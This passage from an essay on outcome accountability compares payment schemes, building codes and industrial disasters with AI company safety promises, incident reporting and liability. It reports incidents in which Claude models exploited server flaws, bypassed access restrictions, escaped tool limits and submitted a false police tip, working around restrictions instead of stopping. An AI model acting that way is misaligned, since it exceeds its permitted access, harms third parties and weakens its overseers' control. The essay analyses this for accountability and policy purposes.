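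The higher fees did not stop providers from favouring people who were easier to help. Newton and colleagues, who evaluated the programme for the government in 2012, reported that advisers gave the most support to people closest to being ready for work. The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, found in *The Work Programme* (2014) that providers planned to spend 54 percent less on each of the hardest-to-help participants than they had said in their bids.

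A provider can lose money on people who are harder to help, even when the fee for them is much larger. If £1,000 of help raises a young person's chance of a job by 30 percentage points, the provider earns £1,140 on average. If the same help raises a long-term sick person's chance by 5 points, the provider earns £685 on average, which is less than the help cost. Fees varied by the type of benefit a person received, but people on the same benefit can differ greatly in how hard they are to help, so providers could still choose the easier ones.

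In *Outcome-based payment schemes* (2015), the National Audit Office set out when payment by results is likely to suit a service. Its main conditions were roughly these:

- The government can turn its aims into outcomes that somebody can measure, for a clearly defined group of people.
- It has a baseline and can estimate what would have happened anyway, so that it can attribute results to the provider.
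- The outcome appears fairly soon after the work.
- Providers respond to money, can bear the financial risk, and know enough about what works to estimate their costs.
- The public can tolerate a failure of the service.

The Work Programme met more of these conditions than Troubled Families did. The government had at least estimated how many people would have found work without help, and it used the estimate to set the minimum performance it required of providers. Few public services meet all of the conditions, and the last one excludes any service whose failure would be a disaster.

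### Houses that had to last fifty years

New Zealand also wrote outcomes into its building rules. Under the Building Act 1991, a new code described how a building should perform instead of how to construct it. Outside walls had to keep out water that could cause damage, and the structure generally had to last at least 50 years. Builders could follow an approved design, or use their own if they convinced the local council or a private certifier that it would meet the code.

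In the 1990s, many builders built Mediterranean-style houses with flat plaster-like cladding and little or no roof overhang. Water got in through small cracks and badly sealed joints and could not easily get out. From the mid-1990s, builders could also use untreated pine for the frames, which rotted quickly once wet. The damage was inside the walls, so owners often did not find it for years.

An inspector can see whether a wall has a drainage gap but not whether the wall will last 50 years. To apply the standard, councils and certifiers had to predict how a new combination of materials would behave, often relying on a manufacturer's assurances. Private certifiers also competed for the builders' business. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2003) concluded that the reformers had given builders flexibility without enough accountability.

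In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, with a possible range of 22,000 to 89,000, and that the cost was about $11.3 billion. Many owners had nobody to sue, because developers had often set up a company for a single project and closed it afterwards, and the law barred claims more than ten years after the building work. Councils could not close down, and a court could make a council pay an entire judgment if the others at fault had no money. Under a scheme that began in 2011, the government and a participating council each paid a quarter of an owner's agreed repair costs, and the owner paid the rest.

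Performance standards were only part of the cause. The decision to allow untreated timber changed a detailed technical standard, the kind of rule the new code was meant to make less important. Vancouver had a similar crisis with leaking apartment blocks at about the same time, under a more prescriptive code. New Zealand kept its performance-based code, but the Building Act 2004 tightened the checks by introducing licences for builders and accreditation for the councils that approve their work.

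Holding builders to the outcome could still have worked if they had expected to pay for the damage. But even a strict 50-year standard does little to deter a builder whose company will have closed before the walls rot.

### Experiments on process and outcome accountability

Psychologists have tested a related distinction on individuals. People under process accountability know they will have to justify how they reached a decision, while people under outcome accountability know others will judge them by how it turned out. Process accountability and accountability for outputs both concern the work rather than its effects, but they differ, since a report can be on time and badly reasoned.

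Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed the research and favoured holding people accountable for their process rather than their outcomes. They concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully only under specific conditions. People must learn that they will be held accountable before they make up their minds, and must not know which answer the audience wants. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and care more about how people reason than about a particular outcome.

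In one of the experiments behind this view, Simonson and Staw (1992) asked business students which of two beers should get extra marketing money. The students then learned that their choice had sold badly, and divided a further budget between the two. Those who expected to be judged on their reasoning put less of the new money into the failing beer than those who expected to be judged on the results. A likely explanation is that people who will be judged on results want their first decision to succeed, so they keep funding it.

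Later work narrows the case for process accountability. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, found that process accountability encourages people to stick to accepted practice and that outcome accountability encourages them to depart from it. Which is better depends on how good the accepted practice is. In a young field such as AI safety testing, where experts still disagree about what good practice is, judging companies by whether they followed accepted practice could preserve mistakes.

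In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Forecasters who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for reasoning shared more useful knowledge, which improved other people's forecasts. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than those who answered only for reasoning, and better at sharing knowledge than those who answered only for accuracy.

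The tournament suited outcome accountability unusually well. Forecasters learned the right answers within months, so they could correct their methods, and they answered so many questions that luck on any one of them had little effect on their overall score. The students in the beer experiment had only one bad result and no time to learn from it.

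## When the outcome is a rare catastrophe

The worst things AI might do, such as helping a terrorist start a pandemic, are too rare and too harmful for anyone to learn from them the way the forecasters learned from their mistakes. As long as none of them happens, the only outcome to judge a company by is its clean record, and a short clean record is very weak evidence that the company is safe.

### What a clean record rules out

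Suppose a company's work has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe every year. Suppose also that the years are independent, so that one safe year makes the next neither safer nor more dangerous. The chance of getting through one year without a catastrophe is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest risk that n clean years leave open, set that chance to 5 percent, the usual cut-off for treating luck as an implausible explanation:

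(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this the upper 95 percent confidence bound. If the true yearly risk were higher, that many years without a catastrophe would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Clean years | Highest yearly risk not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For long records, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of years. Showing that the annual risk is at most 1 percent therefore takes 299 years without a catastrophe, and showing that it is at most one in 10,000 takes almost 30,000 years.

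The 63 percent figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, and three years without a catastrophe fit a risk of zero even better. But such a record hardly helps to distinguish a careful company from a reckless one. A company with a yearly risk of one in a thousand has a 99.7 percent chance of three clean years, and a company with a risk of one in ten has a 73 percent chance, so someone judging by outcomes would usually rate them the same. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, since it is a hundred times more likely at the second company, but that evidence would come only after the harm. The people in charge may also have left by then. A chief executive who runs a company for five years at a risk of 1 percent a year has a 95 percent chance of leaving before any catastrophe happens.

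Even these weak conclusions need the two assumptions, and neither fits AI well. The risk is unlikely to be constant because the product keeps changing, and a company's record describes models it has already replaced. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated in February that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and agents have improved a great deal since. If a risk starts at 0.5 percent and doubles every year, a company has an 85 percent chance of going five years without a catastrophe, and then faces a 16 percent risk in the sixth. Safety work could also push the risk down, in which case an old record would overstate it.

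The assumption of independence also fails. If thieves copy a model this year, they will still have it next year. Companies that build models in similar ways may share the same hidden flaw, so ten companies with three clean years each may provide less evidence than thirty independent years. For human extinction, the record would be clean whatever the risk had been, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. Philosophers disagree about how much such a record can show.

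### The injury rate at Texas City

One alternative is to judge a company by a smaller harm that happens often enough to measure. BP did this at its refinery in Texas City, Texas, by tracking how often workers got hurt.

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting one of the refinery's units overfilled a tower. At one point the liquid was 158 feet high, but the control system showed about 8 feet. Flammable liquid spilled from a vent stack, and its vapour exploded. Managers had allowed occupied trailers dangerously close to the unit. The explosion killed fifteen people and injured more than 170.

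Eight months earlier, the refinery had reported its "best ever" injury rate to a senior BP executive. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found that leaks from the refinery's pipes and tanks had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Three people died at the site in 2004, and BP raised the site's bonuses anyway. The refinery's business plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever".

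The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by the former US secretary of state James Baker, accepted that BP had made its workers considerably safer from ordinary injuries. BP's injury rate was genuine, but the company mistakenly treated it as evidence about process safety, which means preventing the fires, explosions and toxic releases that happen when a plant loses control of its materials. Most refinery injuries come from falls and similar accidents, which handrails and seat belts prevent, but those measures don't address process hazards such as a faulty level gauge.

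Baker's panel also warned that time without a process accident can be dangerous, because people "forget to be afraid". Consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion found another reason for the neglect. Managers were judged on injuries that happened while they were in the job, but the results of skimping on maintenance might appear "later, on someone else's watch".

The regulator had a similar problem. According to CBS News, the Board found that the federal workplace safety agency had carried out one planned process safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998. The agency's focus on sites with high injury rates had drawn its attention away from rarer and deadlier accidents.

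Investigators who know that a plant exploded will find warnings in its files, but it is harder to find out how many plants with similar files never explode. The panel noted that BP was not the only company to rely on injury rates. Texas City therefore doesn't show that a count of leaks would have predicted the explosion, though it does show that an accurate outcome measure can improve while a different, much worse outcome becomes more likely. An AI company could make the same mistake by relying on, for example, the number of users who complain about offensive answers, which may be unrelated to whether the model would help somebody build a weapon.

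### Safety bonuses after Deepwater Horizon

Transocean used a more sophisticated measure, which also failed. The company owned the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing eleven people and starting a huge oil spill from a BP well. The following spring, it told shareholders that by its own statistics 2010 had been the "best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Those statistics included deaths but gave them very little weight, contrary to the objection in *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (Barr, 2011) that they ignored the eleven deaths.

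Transocean (2011) explained the arithmetic in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which had questioned the claim. A quarter of each executive's bonus depended on safety, and half of that quarter depended on the rate of recordable injuries. This rate counts a death as one case, the same as an injury that needs more than first aid. The other half depended on "potential severity", which scored each incident by how badly it could have hurt someone, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death. Incidents across the fleet scored 7,133 in total that year. Even if each of the eleven deaths had scored 30 separately, they would have made up less than 5 percent of the total.

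The potential severity score was an attempt to learn from near misses, events that could have done serious harm but didn't. A heavy tool that fell from a height and hit nobody could still score 30. But the scale stopped at one death, so an incident that could have killed everybody on board could not score higher than one that could have killed one person. The scores were also added together, so having fewer minor incidents could offset a disaster in the total.

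Under the formula, the executives had earned 115 percent of their target safety bonus. At the chief executive's suggestion, the board's pay committee paid nothing for the half based on injuries but paid the half based on potential severity, which left 67.4 percent. The committee had been stricter a year earlier, when Transocean withheld the executives' entire bonus after fatal accidents in four regions. According to Dittrick's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* (2011), senior executives said after the press reports that they would donate their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

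The committee was right to overrule its formula, and it could do so because it had kept the power to use its judgement. A contract that paid strictly by the formula would have rewarded the executives for an above-target year.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety engineers try to avoid such mistakes by watching two kinds of indicator. A leading indicator shows whether people are doing what keeps the plant safe, such as inspecting equipment on time. A lagging indicator shows that something has already gone wrong, such as a leak or a near miss. The Board repeats a comparison between a company that watches only lagging indicators and a driver who watches only the rear-view mirror.

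Most leading indicators measure activities or outputs, and most lagging ones measure intermediate outcomes. A near miss can be both, because it comes after one safeguard has failed but may come before a catastrophe. The same approach would look something like this at an AI company:

| Catastrophe to prevent | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a powerful model | Share of access permissions reviewed on time | Intrusions that got past at least one defence |
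| Use of a model to make a weapon | Days taken to fix a flaw that testers report | Dangerous answers found in samples of real use |
| A model acting against its developer's wishes | Share of the model's work that monitors cover | Cases in which the model got around a restriction |

People can meet leading indicators, like other output measures, without doing the work properly. At Texas City, staff had ticked off a safety analysis for the trailers though nobody had seriously analysed the hazard. They had also marked an outdated start-up procedure as up to date. In 2003 BP stopped counting the completion of process safety tasks towards bonuses, but removing this incentive did not help. The share of tasks completed fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004.

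Each kind of indicator is therefore a partial check on the other. If inspections are all on time but leaks are rising, either the inspections are poor or they cover the wrong things. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* records its advice that BP's senior executives use both kinds, and the industry has since adopted standards for process safety indicators. Refineries could learn which leaks matter from decades of accidents, whereas AI companies are mostly guessing which small failures lead to large ones.

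### Making companies pay for harm

Liability is the oldest form of outcome accountability. A court doesn't have to know in advance which precautions a company should take, because the company can work that out if it expects to pay for the harm it causes.

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analysed what happens when the harm is larger than everything the injurer owns. Suppose an AI company worth $50 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, and a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents an expected $5 billion of harm a year, so it is well worth buying. But the company can't lose more than its $50 billion, so the safeguard saves it an expected $250 million a year, and a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

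Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy. An insurer that must pay for the harm has reason to inspect the company and charge more if its precautions are poor. Shavell later found that insurance can restore the incentive to take precautions if the insurer can observe them, but can weaken it if the insurer can't, since the company then pays the same premium however careless it is. No insurer could pay $1 trillion for an AI catastrophe, so any policy would have a limit, and the original problem would return for harm beyond it. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and without any they have only the clean record and its very wide bound.

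The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes harm that the company can afford to pay for, but the same failure could have caused harm that it couldn't, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose a system does $10 million of damage, and the failure had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster was another $10 million, so the company would pay $20 million. Companies would then pay for catastrophic risk when smaller harms occur, while they still have the money.

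The proposal has the right structure, because it attaches the penalty to events that are common enough to occur in practice. But the court has to estimate the one in 100,000, and the right addition is $1 million if the true figure is one in a million, or $1 billion if it is one in a thousand. Expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much. Courts would also have to change their usual practice of reserving punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

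Liability should work much better for harms that are frequent and traceable, and several lawsuits are now testing this. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October, after Florida did in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different age groups.

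These cases avoid most of the problems that a catastrophe would pose for liability, because the victims are identifiable, the conversations may survive as evidence, and OpenAI could probably pay for an individual injury. Causation is still hard to prove. A chat log doesn't show what a suicidal person would have done without the chatbot, and with so many users, some will come to harm soon after a conversation that played no part in it. The states have partly avoided this question by challenging what OpenAI said about its product, which is closer to an output. If the suits fail because nobody can prove causation, liability will look unpromising for harms that are harder to trace. Even a successful suit would reveal little about whether the threat of a lawsuit can prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the defendant.

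### Learning from near misses

Incidents that fall short of catastrophe are intermediate outcomes, and they happen often enough for statistics to be of some use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives an example. To test the hacking ability of a model called Claude Mythos 5, the UK's AI Security Institute asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and in 9 of 43 runs the model acted outside the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

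If the runs were independent, 9 out of 43 implies an underlying rate of roughly 11 to 35 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The top of that range is about three times the bottom, whereas a record without any catastrophes sets no lower limit on the risk. But the estimate covers one hacking exercise with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, and nobody knows how to convert it into the chance of a disaster in ordinary use.

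Anthropic disclosed a broader set of incidents two weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on real websites and servers:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form that the model should not have submitted
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
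- using link-shortening services to escape the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether the impact was minimal.

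One organisation that did become known is the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. They first heard of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. According to The Business Times (October 2026), the police called the delay, which they put at two months, "unacceptable".

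The false tip had a trivial outcome, but it was more serious as a near miss because the spam filter that stopped it belonged to someone else. Anthropic described most of the incidents as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. That tendency would matter a great deal in a more capable model with access to something more important than a web form. How much the near miss should count against Anthropic depends on what else could plausibly have happened. Transocean tried to reduce the same kind of judgement to a number with its severity scale.

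### What companies must report

California and the European Union have both made some incident reporting compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

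- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

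Only the last of these can be a near miss. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the company would not have to report it under this heading unless somebody got hurt. Large developers that fail to report face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the Office must publish anonymised summaries every year from January 2027.

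The EU's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. An accompanying code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines for a first report: two days for disrupted infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It also sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights, which are an important kind of near miss that California's law leaves out. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining companies in August 2026.

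The false tip would probably not count as a reportable incident in California or under the EU code, because it injured nobody and involved no deception of Anthropic. The deadlines might not have shortened the 81 days either, because they run from when the company finds out about an incident. A company that searches its records carefully will therefore face more deadlines than one that never looks, which may face none.

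### More incidents or better detection

The number of incidents a company reports is the number that happened, multiplied by the share it detected and the share of those it disclosed. Suppose a company has 100 incidents in one year, detects 20 percent of them and discloses half of those, so it reports 10. The next year it has 60 incidents, 40 percent fewer, but it detects 60 percent of them and discloses 90 percent of those, so its reports roughly triple to about 32.

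Anthropic's own count has gone up in this way. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January. The count rose because the first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for the evaluation group METR, not because Claude had become more dangerous. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan picked out. This search found the same four cases and no others as severe. That is reassuring, though a model reviewing the work of related models might miss the same things they do.

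Several methods can help show whether a change in reported incidents reflects a change in detection or in safety. A company can run its newest search on old records, as Anthropic did, so that both years are searched the same way. It can report how many transcripts it searched as well as how many incidents it found. Someone could also plant staged incidents in the records and measure what share the search catches. Serious incidents are usually harder to overlook, so if reports of minor incidents rise while reports of serious ones stay level, better detection is the likelier explanation.

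Penalties affect the share of incidents that companies disclose, and may affect how hard they look for them. The Texas City refinery's business plan listed as one of its main risks that the site was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences". The head of the refinery had meanwhile introduced a policy called "Just Culture", safety researchers' term for protecting people who report honest mistakes and punishing only reckless behaviour. The policy spared genuine mistakes on paper, but he combined it with more frequent punishment to create a "culture of discipline". Of eight earlier incidents involving the vent system that failed in 2005, three were missing from every BP database, and BP had investigated only two as safety incidents.

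In US aviation, pilots can report their own errors confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. AI regulators could offer a similar waiver for near misses, while leaving anyone who was harmed free to sue. Unlike a pilot, however, an AI company has more to fear from customers and newspapers than from a regulator. Anthropic's October report brought it a week of bad headlines that a less open company would have avoided, and a $1 million fine for hiding an incident would be small compared with losing one large contract.

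Weil's extra damages would make this worse, because each near miss a company disclosed could become evidence in a lawsuit. Penalizing concealment more heavily than the incident itself would help, but only with incidents the company has found. To address undiscovered incidents, a regulator would have to require companies to search for them, for example by setting how much of a model's activity a company must review and how many planted incidents it must catch.

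## What AI companies have promised, and what would count as keeping it

AI companies have mostly promised computing power, tests, reports, limits on risk that they set themselves, and precautions that depend on what a model can do. They have seldom promised that nobody will come to harm. Outsiders need different evidence to check whether a company has kept each kind of promise, and sometimes that evidence doesn't exist.

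### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to find out, within four years, how people could keep control of AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It called the work "superalignment" and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". This is an input promise, and it is unusually exact for the industry.

OpenAI didn't explain how to count the computing power it pledged. Computing power that a company has "secured" might include chips it has ordered but not received, and the team might get its share evenly over the four years or mostly at the end. The words "to date" also fixed the amount, so people who remember the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power overstate it. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of hardware in July 2023 and therefore owed the team 20. If its hardware doubled every year, it would have 1,600 units four years later, and the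 team's 20 would be 1.25 percent of them.

The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The same month, the journalist Jeremy Kahn cited people who knew the team's work and reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the promised 20 percent. OpenAI could still have kept the promise, because three of the four years remained and it could have given the hardware to safety researchers on other teams, but it published no figures that would let anyone check whether it did.

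An auditor with the company's usage logs could have quickly checked whether it supplied the promised hardware, but no auditor had the right to see them. Even if the company had kept its promise, that would have shown little, because a company can supply the hardware and still get poor research from it. A broken promise is more informative, since a company that withholds what it promised has probably changed its priorities.

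### Tests and reports

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and eight more companies joined them in September. They promised an activity, "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", and an output, published reports on "all new significant model public releases". The UK and Republic of Korea governments included both promises, in much the same words, in the Seoul text the following year.

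The testing promise is easy to keep, because it sets no minimum amount of testing. A company that lets one outside expert attack a model for an afternoon has arguably kept it. The reporting promise is firmer, since anyone can see whether a report exists, but it has no deadline and its scope is unclear. It applied to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If the frontier stays fixed at those models, nearly every later release needs a report. If it moves as models improve, a company can release a new model slightly weaker than its best one and owe no report.

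The companies' record on reports is mixed, and lateness is a common fault:

- OpenAI launched its research agent, Deep Research, on 2 February 2025 and published the safety report 23 days later.
- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short report 22 days later. It had called the release experimental.
- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, on the ground that it was not a frontier model.
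- xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its report six weeks later.

In August 2025, sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google could reply that its commitments set no deadline for publishing a report on a model. A deadline matters because a report published three weeks after a model's release is too late to warn its first users. New Zealand's purchase agreements did set deadlines for outputs.

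The latest White House promise goes beyond outputs in one place. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the two-page accord that six companies signed in September 2026. Most of it concerns monitoring, audits and board oversight, but companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. A single confirmed incident would break this commitment because it concerns what happens in the world.

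The companies risked at least their reputations with this wording, because three of them (Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI) had recently disclosed incidents of this kind. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Keeping risk below a line

The Seoul text lists eight items under its three "outcomes". Companies promise to assess risks, set out thresholds, explain how they will stay within them, describe their procedures, invest in getting better at all this, assign people to do it, publish information about it, and explain which outsiders take part. These are all activities and documents, so a company could do all eight competently and still release a dangerous model.

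In the fourth item, companies also "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. This is a promise about a state of affairs, and as written it is the strongest in any of these texts. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own risks, so a company could publicly break the promise only by announcing that a model exceeded the company's threshold and then releasing it anyway.

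The text seems to address this problem at the end, where it states that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but it does not specify who should be able to assess this. Companies can also withhold commercially sensitive information if publishing it would do more harm than good, though they should still share more detail with governments. Their approaches to all eight items "may evolve", as long as they publish their reasons.

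The part with a deadline was easier to judge. The sixteen companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish a safety framework, and most published something. xAI put out a draft, promised a final version within three months, missed that deadline and published it in August.

### "If a model can do this, we will do that first"

The frameworks consist mainly of conditional promises. A company names a dangerous ability, such as giving an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon, and promises to have certain precautions in place before it releases a model with that ability. This approach is attractive because people can support it without agreeing on how soon the danger will come. Even a sceptic who thinks models will never be able to help with weapons can accept the promise, since they expect that the precautions will never be required.

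Such promises have changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and filters against questions about weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold that required them. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither company was sure its model had crossed the threshold, so a narrow reading of its promise would not have required these precautions.

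A company that faces an inconvenient condition has four ways to satisfy it:

1. It can take the precaution.
2. It can conclude that the model does not have the dangerous ability.
3. It can redefine the ability, so that the model no longer qualifies.
4. It can weaken the precaution.

In every case the company can truthfully report that it followed its policy. New Zealand's chief executives often drafted their own purchase agreements too, but a minister had to sign them. Unlike an AI company, a department could not change the terms alone in the middle of the year.

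Anthropic weakened a precaution in its own policy eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet, which no longer covered sophisticated insiders who abuse their access to the company's systems. The company listed the change in its record of revisions. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had lowered the requirement just before having to meet it.

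#### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. In its first policy, from 2023, it had promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with what its models could do. Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional form of that promise. It separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what the company thought the whole industry should do, and moved the most demanding precautions into the second group. According to TIME, Anthropic would now consider delaying development if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

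Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors went ahead would not help anyone. This is a serious argument, because a careful company that drops out may leave the field to careless ones. But it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, worried that without sharp thresholds the danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

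Other parts of the policy became firmer. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of dated safety goals. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a chain of eight claims about whether the company's models might secretly work against it, a list of ways the argument could be wrong, and a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. Those changes include revised thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

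Anthropic calls the policy "a voluntary framework" and has kept revising it. Versions 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4 took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. The company publishes a marked-up copy with each version, showing every change. This is much better than changing the policy without notice, but it doesn't give people any say in the changes.

One of the roadmap goals shows how well a dated promise can work. In February 2026 Anthropic promised that by 1 January 2027 it would build an internal method of attacking its own filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match everything that the hundreds of participants in its public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they report, could find together. The company said in advance how it would judge success and that it had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*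 records that it finished on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its filters for biological weapons. Anthropic set and marked this test itself, but outsiders can at least compare the result with the original wording.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met one of its revised thresholds, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes as the point at which AI assistance doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. The company based this claim on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, in its safety report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about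 where the company's research is heading and the second is about a single model.

Acting on an expectation is prudent here, because a doubling can be measured only after it has happened. But it also means that nobody outside Anthropic could have shown the company to be wrong if it had decided the other way. Anthropic made its announcement in a prospectus, and investors can sue over materially false statements in a prospectus, so its claims about this threshold may be more enforceable than the policy that contains it.

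#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, reducing four levels of risk to two, "high" and "critical". A model that reaches high capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches critical capability also needs them during development. The framework no longer covers political persuasion, which OpenAI chose to handle through its rules for users and for model behaviour.

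The most controversial addition was a clause saying that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment, and to remain more protective than the competitor. With those conditions, the clause is more honest than a promise the company would abandon under pressure, but it also lets OpenAI loosen its requirements in response to the least careful company in the industry. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, noticed that the new version also no longer required tests of models that had been trained further for a particular use, a change the company had left out of its summary.

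Google DeepMind's framework became firmer between its first version, in May 2024, and its third, in September 2025. The company added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and it began to address models that might resist being changed or shut down. It also promised to review a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, before releasing a model that reaches certain thresholds. The third version extended this to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. However, the framework's security levels are recommendations, so it would be hard for Google to break them. Google made them recommendations partly because it thinks such protection does little good unless other companies adopt it too.

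#### What a revisable promise is worth

A promise constrains a company only when keeping it conflicts with the company's other interests, which is also when the company most wants to change it. If the company can change the promise at any time, the promise is good evidence of what the company intends now but weak evidence of what it will do under pressure.

Forbidding revisions would probably be a mistake, though. Companies wrote the early frameworks when they knew little about how to measure dangerous abilities, and some of the original thresholds proved too vague to apply. A company that could never correct its promises would also make fewer of them. Forbidding revisions would not necessarily prevent gaming either, since Bevan and Hood found plenty of it in England's health service, where hospitals could not rewrite their national targets.

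### The training delay

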